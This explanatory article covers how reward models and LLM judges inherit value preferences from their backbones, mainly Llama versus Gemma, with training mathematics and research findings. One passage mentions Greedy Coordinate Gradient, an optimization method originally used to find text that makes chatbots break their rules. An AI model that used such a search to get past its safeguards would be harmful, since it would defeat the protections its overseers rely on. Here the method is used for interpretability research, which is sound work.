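# How reward models and LLM judges inherit preferences from the language model they are built on

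## How a language model is turned into a reward model or a judge

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that rates how good the answer is. AI companies use these scores to train the language models behind chatbots. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Developers want the scores to approximate human judgment, so they have people (or, increasingly, other AI systems) compare pairs of answers, and they train the reward model to predict which answer is preferred.

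Developers almost always build a reward model from a language model that has already been trained on a large amount of text. They replace its last layer and continue training it on the comparisons. The model they start from is called the backbone. It already favours some words and kinds of answer over others, and those preferences may carry over into the reward model's scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models trained on the same preferences but with different backbones. For "the greatest thing ever", the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, while the one built on Google's Gemma scored "Love" highest.

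Developers also use large language models (LLMs) as judges by prompting them to compare or grade answers. Prompting doesn't change the network, so the question of inherited preferences applies to LLM judges too.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, in web pages, books and code. The resulting pretrained model continues text. It has no explicit interface for following instructions, as Nathan Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and it may respond to a question with more questions.

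All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. SFT can be done with few examples. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Meta stopped at 27,540 examples for the chat models of *Llama 2* (2023).

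After the model has learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the next stage uses comparisons between answers. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model was trained on the rankings. The SFT model then became the policy, which is the model being trained to earn higher reward. It answered another 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) trained it to increase the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT model's word probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

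Many recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, starts with Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 and applies SFT, then DPO, then this kind of reinforcement learning. The institute published the weights from each step. Each saved set of weights is called a checkpoint, and a chain of checkpoints that starts from one pretrained model is called a lineage. Newer pipelines can be less linear. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning, then trained a single model to match their outputs.

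A backbone with "Instruct" or "chat" in its name has therefore usually gone through preference training already, often against somebody's earlier reward model.

### From predicting tokens to giving a score

Inside a language model, each position in the text has a hidden state, a list of up to several thousand numbers that the network has computed from everything before that point. The final layer turns this list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers delete that layer and put in a much smaller one, the scoring head, which turns the hidden state into one number. In *CRISP* (2026), a paper on teaching reward models cultural norms, the formula is

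$$r(x, y) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$ the hidden state at the last token, $\mathbf{w}$ a list of weights (one for each number in the hidden state) and $b$ a constant. The head starts with random weights, and everything else starts as a copy of the backbone. For the Llama 2 reward models, Meta kept the architecture and hyperparameters identical to the backbone's apart from the head. The score depends on the text only through $\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$, which is why *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) calls that vector the "Reward Token Embedding".

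Training uses preference data, meaning pairs of answers to one prompt with a label for the better one. The standard loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts a difference in reward into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer people chose. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% chance that the first answer wins, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the raters had picked the other answer, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have pushed the scores much more strongly towards the opposite order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores,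 so adding ten points to both does not affect it. Raw scores from two different reward models are therefore not comparable, and OpenAI's researchers had to shift theirs to a mean of zero on the human-written examples before using them.

The loss rewards any property that separates chosen from rejected answers, whatever the raters' actual reason. Which property training picks up depends heavily on what the hidden state already encodes. For one pair, a step of gradient descent changes the head's weights by

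$$\Delta\mathbf{w} = \eta\,(1-p)\,(\mathbf{h}_{\text{chosen}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $p$ is the probability given to the correct answer (0.69 above) and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Imagine that the chosen answer is both more polite and more accurate, and that the backbone encodes politeness strongly and accuracy faintly: the two hidden states differ by 2 units along the politeness direction and by 0.1 along the accuracy direction. The step moves the weight on politeness 20 times as far. The score then multiplies each weight by the feature once more, so politeness adds 400 times as much to the new gap between the two scores. As the gap widens, $p$ approaches 1, the steps shrink towards nothing, and little pressure remains to make use of accuracy.

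Training normally changes the backbone too. But adding a new feature requires coordinated changes across many layers, while using an existing one requires only a weight in the head, and developers keep the changes small. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), a widely copied recipe, used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for an 8-billion-parameter backbone, over two passes through about 80,000 pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, in a reward model that also handles images, freezing the layers taken from Meta's text-only reward model generally improved accuracy, especially where scoring required knowledge or a sense of good language. This suggests that the existing features are worth preserving. Experiments are still needed to determine how much of a backbone's preferences remain after training on a large set of preference pairs.

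### Prompted judges

An LLM judge keeps its original output layer and gives its verdict in words. To compare GPT-4 with their Llama 2 reward models, Meta's researchers gave it two answers and the instruction "Choose the best answer between A and B." GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 58.6% of Meta's helpfulness test pairs, compared with 63.2% for the reward model Meta had trained to score helpfulness.

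The wording of the request affects how a judge evaluates answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried two versions with each judge in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which an evaluator usually has to find the one correct answer among four. One version showed the judge all four answers and asked it to pick the best, while the other asked it to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10. The separate ratings were coarse, and judges often gave several answers the same rating, whereas a scoring head almost never produces an exact tie. When the answers are shown side by side, a judge may favour whichever comes first. The usual remedy, which *RightDiff* (2026) also uses, is to run each comparison in both orders and average the accuracy.

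*RightDiff* concerns a hybrid called the generative reward model, a language model trained to write out its judgment as a judge does. Its developers fine-tuned two backbones on 50,000 comparisons with judgments from a much larger Qwen model, then applied reinforcement learning on another 5,000. Such a model can take on preferences from its training judgments as well as from its backbone. A purely prompted judge has had no such training, which leaves only the backbone and the prompt as possible sources of a bias.

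### Which checkpoint developers start from

In the main text of the InstructGPT paper, the reward model starts from the SFT model. According to the appendix, however, the final version started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public question-answering and language-understanding datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". The appendix also reports similar results when starting from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model, so the choice seemed minor in 2022. Even with similar results overall, the versions may still have given high scores to different kinds of answer.

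Meta's researchers gave a reason for this choice a year later. They started the Llama 2 reward models from chat model checkpoints so that the reward models would have the same knowledge as the chat model. A reward model that lacks a fact cannot distinguish a true statement of it from an invented one, and the researchers warned that this mismatch could lead to favouring hallucinations. Their reasoning is sensible, but it also implies that reward models inherit preferences, because the same weights encode the chat model's knowledge and its preferences, and nothing in the conversion separates the two.

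Open-source developers mostly take the strongest post-trained model they can download. *Skywork-Reward* used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B. Its successor, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), trained eight reward models on Llama 3 and Qwen3 backbones with 26 million pairs and the plain Bradley-Terry loss. It also found that 16 of the top 20 models on the leaderboard of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, shared a backbone, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the top 30 entries in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. It called Llama the default choice but showed that the best backbone of similar size scored between 3% and 14% higher. Because so few backbones are in use,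 a quirk in one of them can spread to many reward models and to the chatbots trained with them.

Developers have a practical reason to build a reward model from the same lineage as the policy it will train. Malik and colleagues trained a policy, the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, against reward models with different starting points. One reward model started from that same checkpoint and scored 67.9 on their benchmark. Another started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares Tülu's pretrained network but has Meta's post-training, and scored 72.9 with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes. Despite its higher score, the second reward model raised the policy's average on nine downstream tasks only from 54.1 to 54.5, while the one built from the policy's own checkpoint raised it to 60.4. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe and apply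 it to a backbone from their policy's lineage. Developers who follow this advice strictly give the policy and its evaluator the same starting preferences.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses an existing reward model, the Qwen3 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, to keep that stage of the recipe reproducible. Another team had therefore chosen the reward model's backbone. DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models for DeepSeek-V4 (2026). On tasks without a simple check, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model and grades answers against written criteria, so the policy and the evaluator are the same network. Reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading. DeepSeek says that this method makes the scores robust, because the model's reasoning ability feeds into its evaluations, and that it needs few human annotations.

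### Three places a bias can come from

A reward model's preference for long answers or flattery, for example, may come from pretraining, from the backbone's post-training, or from the reward model's own preference data. Three kinds of comparison help to distinguish these sources, and Malik and colleagues made all three in a set of 120 reward models. They measured accuracy, not bias, but the same design can be used to study bias.

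Training reward models on the same preference data but with backbones from different families shows what the backbone contributes. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct got 71.6% of the benchmark's mathematics items right, against 61.7% for one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On safety, the Llama model led by 89.6% to 79.8%. The raters' labels cannot explain these gaps, but pretraining text, architecture or post-training can, since the two families differ in all three. Repeating the comparison with pretrained models that have had no post-training rules out post-training as an explanation. Ahrabian and colleagues, who trained reward models from 40 backbones on the same preference data, tuned the learning rate separately for each. This is fair to every backbone, but it means that the learning rate could vary as well as the backbone. Christian and colleagues kept all training settings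 identical in their own runs.

To isolate the effect of post-training, an experimenter takes one pretrained network and builds a reward model on each of its successive checkpoints: pretrained, SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning. This requires a developer who publishes the intermediate stages. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of why chatbots invent references, explains that closed models come without a pretrained version to compare against, so the effect of post-training can't be separated from the effect of which model is used. That study relies on Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, another openly released family. The same few families recur throughout research on reward models, so findings about post-training rest on a handful of training recipes.

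The last comparison keeps the backbone and changes the preference data. On the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint, Malik and colleagues' reward model picked the on-topic answer 71.3% of the time after training on the Tülu preference mix and 93.7% after training on Skywork's, but its score on factual accuracy fell from 74.3% to 62.9%. Preference data can therefore change a reward model substantially. However, GPT-4o labeled all 270,000 pairs in the Tülu mix, so some of the data's apparent influence may come from the preferences of another company's post-trained model rather than human ones. The DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 had also already been trained on that mix, so a reward model that starts there and trains on the mix again gets the same preferences from both its backbone and its data.

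## Llama and Gemma reward models trained on the same preferences

Differences in accuracy between backbones, such as those Ahrabian and colleagues measured, are easy to act on because a developer can choose the better backbone. Values are harder to compare because two reward models can do equally well on a benchmark and still rank freedom and love differently. In two papers, from 2025 and 2026, Christian and colleagues looked for such differences between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. The 2026 paper uses training runs to isolate the influence of the backbone as a whole and a separate test to examine pretraining.

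### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers usually study a reward model by giving it answers written by people or language models, so their findings depend on which answers they used. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this by scoring every possible one-token answer, a method called exhaustive token search. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", gave the reward model each token in its vocabulary as the reply, and ranked all the tokens by score. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000. These include emoji, fragments of code and words in many languages, and a common word may appear several times with different capitals or with a space in front.

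The ten reward models tested came from the RewardBench leaderboard, four of them built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3 models. The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" comes from two models by the same developer, one built on Gemma 2 2B and the other on Llama 3.2 3B. The Gemma model scored "LOVE" at 4.56, followed by "felicity", other spellings of "love", and further down "wonder" and "hope". The Llama model scored "freedom" at 3.36 and also ranked "opportunity", "imagination" and "discovery" highly.

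The Llama model still gave "LOVE" a score of 3.25, just behind the various spellings of "freedom". Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference of 0.11 gives "freedom" a 53% chance of beating "LOVE". Comparing only the top answers therefore exaggerates the models' disagreement, and the rest of the ranking is more informative.

The lowest scores differed too. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model mostly to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues thought this was a sign that training for harmlessness had shaped the Gemma model and training for helpfulness had shaped the Llama model. But the developer had used the same preference data for both, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

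To find out whether the backbone mattered across all ten models, they measured how similarly each pair ranked the tokens, then tested whether a shared backbone, a shared developer, similar size or a similar leaderboard position predicted that similarity. A shared backbone family alone explained 27% of the variance. In a regression with all four factors, leaderboard position had almost all of the explanatory power, and the backbone's contribution no longer reached the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.10). In this sample, though, a model's leaderboard position nearly identifies its backbone. The three largest Gemma models ranked 2, 3 and 5, and all six Llama models ranked between 10 and 20, so these ten models can't show which of the two factors matters.

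Most of the models tended to score frequent English words higher than rare ones, even on the prompt about the worst thing ever. The effect remained significant in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight of the ten for "worst" after adjusting for how positive or negative each word is. Human raters have little reason to care how common a word is, but pretrained language models learn to give common words a higher probability. Christian and colleagues suspect that the reward models inherited this tendency from their backbones. If they are right, comparing backbones will understate inheritance, because it only detects preferences on which the backbones differ.

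### Agency and communion in ten public reward models

For the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues used word lists from psychology instead of inspecting the top answers. The lists cover two categories known as the Big Two. "Agency" refers to concerns with individual goals, such as freedom, success and ability, and "communion" to concerns with relationships, such as love, family and friendship. The lists come from a published dictionary that other researchers had checked against psychological measures. The team also expanded the prompts from 3 to 54 by varying the adjective, the ending ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and the request for a single word. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

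The comparison used the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words for each model and prompt, because raw scores from two reward models have no common scale. On the positive prompts, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The reversal is important because a model that ranks words like "success" higher as answers to "best" and lower as answers to "worst" is responding to what the words mean, not giving them high scores whatever the question.

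The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was between 0.40 and 0.43. If both groups are normally distributed, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Psychologists would call this a small to medium effect.

The effect is also relative, since even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words. Christian and colleagues argue that these differences would carry over into a chatbot trained with the scores, because such training favours the highest-scoring answers. This is plausible, but they did not train a chatbot to check it.

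A repeat of the test used a dictionary of words for five moral foundations: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. On the positive prompts, the Llama models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and the Gemma models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. On the negative prompts, only the ranking of care words clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. That looks more like a general tendency to score certain words highly than a moral judgment, so the agency and communion result is stronger evidence about values.

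The five developers of the public models also used different data and training methods. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama models have 3 or 8 billion. The comparison therefore shows that values vary with the backbone family, but these other differences could explain the variation.

### The same difference in the language models' probabilities

If reward models inherit the difference, it should already exist in the language models they start from. Language models don't produce reward scores, so Christian and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the 54 prompts and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by log probability instead. They used only nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies.

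The instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models. On the positive prompts, agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words ranked higher in Gemma, and this reversed on the negative prompts. The pretrained versions showed the pattern too. This result is the paper's most direct evidence about pretraining, since post-training can't have caused a difference that existed before it.

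The pattern was somewhat weaker in the pretrained models than in the instruction-tuned ones. The three-way interaction between word category, prompt type and model had an F statistic of 43.2 in the pretrained models and 58.3 in the tuned ones, with 208 degrees of freedom in both tests. The interaction therefore accounts for about 17% of the variance left over by the other factors in the pretrained models and about 22% in the tuned ones. Post-training may have strengthened the difference, but a gap of this size could also be noise.

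These statistics make the evidence look broader than it is. The 208 degrees of freedom come from counting each prompt as a separate observation, but the prompts are close paraphrases of two questions. The team also ran the log-probability check on only two backbones, Llama and Gemma. The two differ on agency in the same direction in both their probabilities and their reward scores, but if two families differ on agency at all, the directions would match by chance half the time. The reversal on negative prompts makes a coincidence less likely, though a third backbone would have tested the link better.

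### The implicit reward between two language models

Christian and colleagues also searched without a word list for the largest differences between Llama and Gemma. They used an idea from the mathematics of RLHF, that any difference between two language models can be written as a reward.

With $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ for the model it started from and $r(x,y)$ for the reward, RLHF maximizes

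$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The second term is the penalty for moving away. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets how much that costs. The best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

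Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by $\beta$, training multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by $e$, or about 2.7.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

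The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect their order. DPO is based on this identity, which also holds for two models that share no training history, as long as the first gives some probability to every answer the second can produce. With Gemma as the base and Llama as the result, the log ratio of their probabilities is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. Researchers call this an implicit reward. It describes how the models differ, and neither company used it in training.

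The raw log ratio works poorly in practice. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that neither model would ever give as an answer, and their tiny probabilities can differ by a factor of a thousand for no interesting reason. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With $p$ for the probability in Gemma and $q$ for the probability in Llama, the mixture-weighted log ratio is

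$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The following made-up probabilities show what the weighting does:

| Token | Probability in Gemma | Probability in Llama | Log ratio | Average probability | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word more likely in Gemma | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.95 | 0.4 | −0.78 |
| Word more likely in Llama | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.79 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Junk token | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000000035 |

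By the raw log ratio, the junk token would be the biggest difference between the two models. After weighting, its score is almost zero.

To test the measure, the team created a known difference by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They then checked whether eight candidate measures could recover those words on prompts held out from training. Four measures ranked all ten words in their top ten when the prompt format matched training. When the format differed, the mixture-weighted ratio tied for best with a version weighted only by the second model's probability. The team chose the mixture-weighted ratio because swapping the two models only reverses its ranking.

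For the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the measure ranked "Freedom" highest of 85,517 shared tokens, with a score of 0.50. "Love" ranked second to last at −0.39, just above the Markdown symbol for bold text. The team then compared all the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters with all three sizes of Gemma 2. In all 21 pairings, "Freedom" scored above "Love", and "Love" was one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. The gap generally grew with model size, so using larger models doesn't seem to solve the problem.

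However, the weighted score has a narrower meaning than the reward in the derivation, because the weighting gives most of the influence to words that at least one model is likely to answer with. The result therefore mainly shows that Llama tends to answer "Freedom" and Gemma "Love". This matches the difference between the reward models, but it concerns what the language models write. Finding out whether a scoring head turns likely answers into highly rated ones requires training reward models.

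### How much preference data closes the gap

Christian and colleagues trained reward models on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the Bradley-Terry loss. The data, learning rate, batch size and number of passes were the same for both backbones. One pair of models used all of Skywork's preference data, about 77,000 comparisons. Other pairs used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection called Unified Feedback. The team saved the weights every 1,000 steps and ran an exhaustive token search on each checkpoint to track the rankings during training.

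In the Skywork runs, the gap between Llama and Gemma on agency and communion words was widest at the first checkpoint. Training on the same preference data narrowed the gap over the first four checkpoints, but it stopped narrowing before it closed, with more than half of the 9,578 steps still to go. During training, the Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama model did the opposite, raising its scores for communion words such as "families" and "marriages" and lowering them for agency words such as "accuracy".

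With Unified Feedback, the remaining gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and the team estimates that the models need roughly 100,000 pairs or more to overcome it. The choice between Skywork and Unified Feedback data made little difference. The original Skywork-Reward recipe uses about 80,000 pairs, so developers who follow it would stop before that point. The 26 million pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2 are far more than the team tested.

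The threshold doesn't hold for every backbone. In an exploratory extension with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, the Qwen reward model leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma one. Its gap from Llama did not narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened, and it remained after 106,000 preference pairs. The 100,000 figure comes from comparing Llama and Gemma on one dimension of value, so it can't serve as a general rule for how much data a developer needs.

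Two public models called Generalizable Reward Models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, still differed strikingly on agency and communion after training on more than 630,000 pairs, the largest dataset in the comparison. Their developers used a different loss for most of the training. They kept the backbone's original output layer next to the scoring head and added a loss term that preserves the network's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may also have preserved the backbone's preferences, but say that confirming it would take a more targeted experiment. The original "Love" and "Freedom" models belong to this family, so the best-known example of inheritance comes from a training method that probably encourages it.

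The team's training method may also have encouraged inheritance. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the backbone's weights and trains small matrices added to them. This restricts how far the network can change, so full fine-tuning on the same pairs might have erased more of the gap. The training curves and the effect of data quantity come from single runs scored on a single prompt, so the exact point at which the gap closes is uncertain. The direction of the result is still believable because it recurs across two datasets and several data sizes.

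Even so, these runs provide the clearest evidence that the backbone matters. Two reward models were trained on the same comparisons with the same settings and ended up with different values, so the difference must come from something in the backbones.

### The limits of one-word answers

Developers train reward models on full answers, often several paragraphs long, so a single word is an unusual input. A reward model might rank "freedom" above "love" as a reply to an odd question but show no such preference between two essays. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that short answers limit what they can study, and that comparing tokens across models with different tokenizers requires care. For example, a word that is one token in Gemma but two in Llama can't be included in a comparison of single tokens.

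They reply that the results held across all 54 prompts and that verbs and adjectives showed the same trends as nouns. They also point to longer answers in the 2025 paper. Since nobody can score every possible sentence, the team had used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an optimization method originally developed to find text that makes chatbots break their rules. It starts from a filler string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. For "greatest thing ever", it found short strings containing "LIFE" and "LOVE" that scored above 9, twice as high as the best single token.

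The search answers only part of the objection. It shows that some single-token patterns carry over to short phrases, but the team ran it only on the Gemma 2B reward model, so it can't show that the difference between the Llama and Gemma backbones persists in longer answers. Many of the high-scoring strings were also ungrammatical or full of emoji, unlike anything a chatbot would normally write. A more convincing test would score ordinary paragraphs, matched in quality and length, that argue for independence or for close relationships.

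### The same persistence in chatbots' politeness

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Inside you are many wolves*) found something similar in language models themselves, using a different method. It examined how models balance honesty against kindness. In a typical question, somebody has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five, and asks how it tasted. The model chooses one of eight replies, which are four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

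A mathematical model of polite speech from psychology turns these choices into weights. It treats the speaker as maximizing

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

The informational utility $U_{\text{inf}}$ is high when the listener can work out the true rating, and the social utility $U_{\text{soc}}$ is high when the reply suggests a good rating. The presentational utility $U_{\text{pre}}$ depends on how clearly the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. This balance, $\phi$, ranges from 0 (entirely kind) to 1 (entirely informative).

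Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two feedback datasets, using DPO or PPO, for eight combinations. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. As expected, Anthropic's data, which emphasizes harmlessness, raised the social weight, and UltraFeedback, which emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, raised the informational weight. Both models shifted with the data, but a difference between them remained, as in the reward model runs. With every dataset and training method, Qwen kept a higher informational weight and a lower presentational weight than Llama.

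The exception was $\phi$ under PPO, which settled near 0.7 in all four runs. Under DPO, $\phi$ approached 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. All four PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3. The shared reward model may have moved both policies towards its own balance, although Murthy and colleagues did not test this. They note that ArmoRM had been trained on parts of both feedback datasets and that each run made only one pass through the data.

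This study supports the general claim that a starting model's tendencies persist after preference training, but it measured policies instead of reward models. It also started from instruction-tuned checkpoints, as Christian and colleagues did, so its results can't show that the persistent differences come from pretraining.

### Pretraining or post-training

The title of the 2026 paper attributes the difference to pretraining, but the training experiments alone don't establish this. The team started every reward model from an instruction-tuned backbone, and Google and Meta used different post-training as well as different pretraining. The argument for pretraining depends on the log probabilities, which show that the difference is already present in the pretrained models and remains in the instruction-tuned models and the reward models. That makes pretraining a likely origin, but post-training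 could still have largely determined the form in which the difference reached the reward models. To rule this out, the team would have had to train reward models directly on the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma and look for a gap of similar size.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) found that supervised fine-tuning, a form of post-training, quickly changed the positions language models expressed, in a direction that depended on the data. The study started with pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, sampled their answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at many points in training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase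 in the first 9% of the steps. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supporting answer by 0.15.

Reward models built on the two versions would start with different opinions on immigration, even though both versions share the same pretrained network. This weakens the assumption that an instruction-tuned backbone's values come from pretraining. However, Bhatia and colleagues measured how much training changes a model, while Christian and colleagues measured whether two model families remain different from each other. Both findings can be true, since the same fine-tuning could shift Llama and Gemma substantially in the same direction and leave the difference between them unchanged.

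*Value Drifts* also suggests why preference data leave values in place. Later preference training usually changed the models' positions much less than supervised fine-tuning had. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express very similar values, and a loss that depends on the difference between two answers provides little training signal about a value they share. Preference training could change the model's positions when the team used synthetic pairs whose answers differed in values. The same may be true of reward models. If few comparisons set agency against communion, the backbone's tendency would largely persist even after training on a large amount of data, and the content of the pairs would matter more than their number.

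Swapping the post-training data between pretrained models separates the sources more cleanly. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* for cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own, using three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases in each resulting model. Models that shared a pretrained network had more similar biases than models that shared only instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on the same two datasets supported this result.

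This is good evidence that pretraining can outweigh instruction data, though only for the biases and datasets they tested. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so "pretraining" here includes architecture as well as training text. Itzhak and colleagues examined the language models' own answers, not reward models. The same swap would work for values in reward models. Researchers could fine-tune pretrained Llama and Gemma on each of two instruction datasets, then train a reward model on each of the four results, using the same preferences. If the scores grouped by pretrained network, the case for pretraining would be much stronger. If they grouped by instruction data, developers would have reason to look at post-training first.

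## One pretrained network at successive stages of training

The Tülu 3 8B checkpoints and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained network, so comparing them can show what post-training contributes. If reward models built on them behave differently after training on the same preference data, the difference must come from post-training or from chance variation between runs. Comparing Llama with Gemma can't isolate the effect of post-training, because their pretrained networks also differ.

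### Reward models built on each checkpoint

Ahrabian and colleagues trained a reward model from each checkpoint using HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of fewer than 10,000 comparisons. They tested the reward models on the original RewardBench, which contains about 3,000 pairs of answers in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat questions, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). The table shows accuracy in percent; guessing would give 50%. Hermes 3 is another developer's post-trained version of the same Llama network.

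| Backbone | Chat | Chat hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
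| Hermes 3 8B | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the largest difference, raising the average score by 11.3 points and the safety score by 20. The reward model built on the pretrained network did little better than chance on the harder chat questions. Ahrabian and colleagues think the gains come from the many examples of safety and complex conversation in post-training data.

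DPO and reinforcement learning then lowered the reward model's score by four points. Almost half of that drop came from reasoning, where the final Tülu checkpoint did slightly worse than the pretrained network. This was unexpected because Tülu's reinforcement learning stage is meant to improve mathematics. Ahrabian and colleagues note that 69% of the reasoning items test code, and suggest that training for human alignment slightly degrades other abilities. They leave the question open because they had only a few public checkpoints to test.

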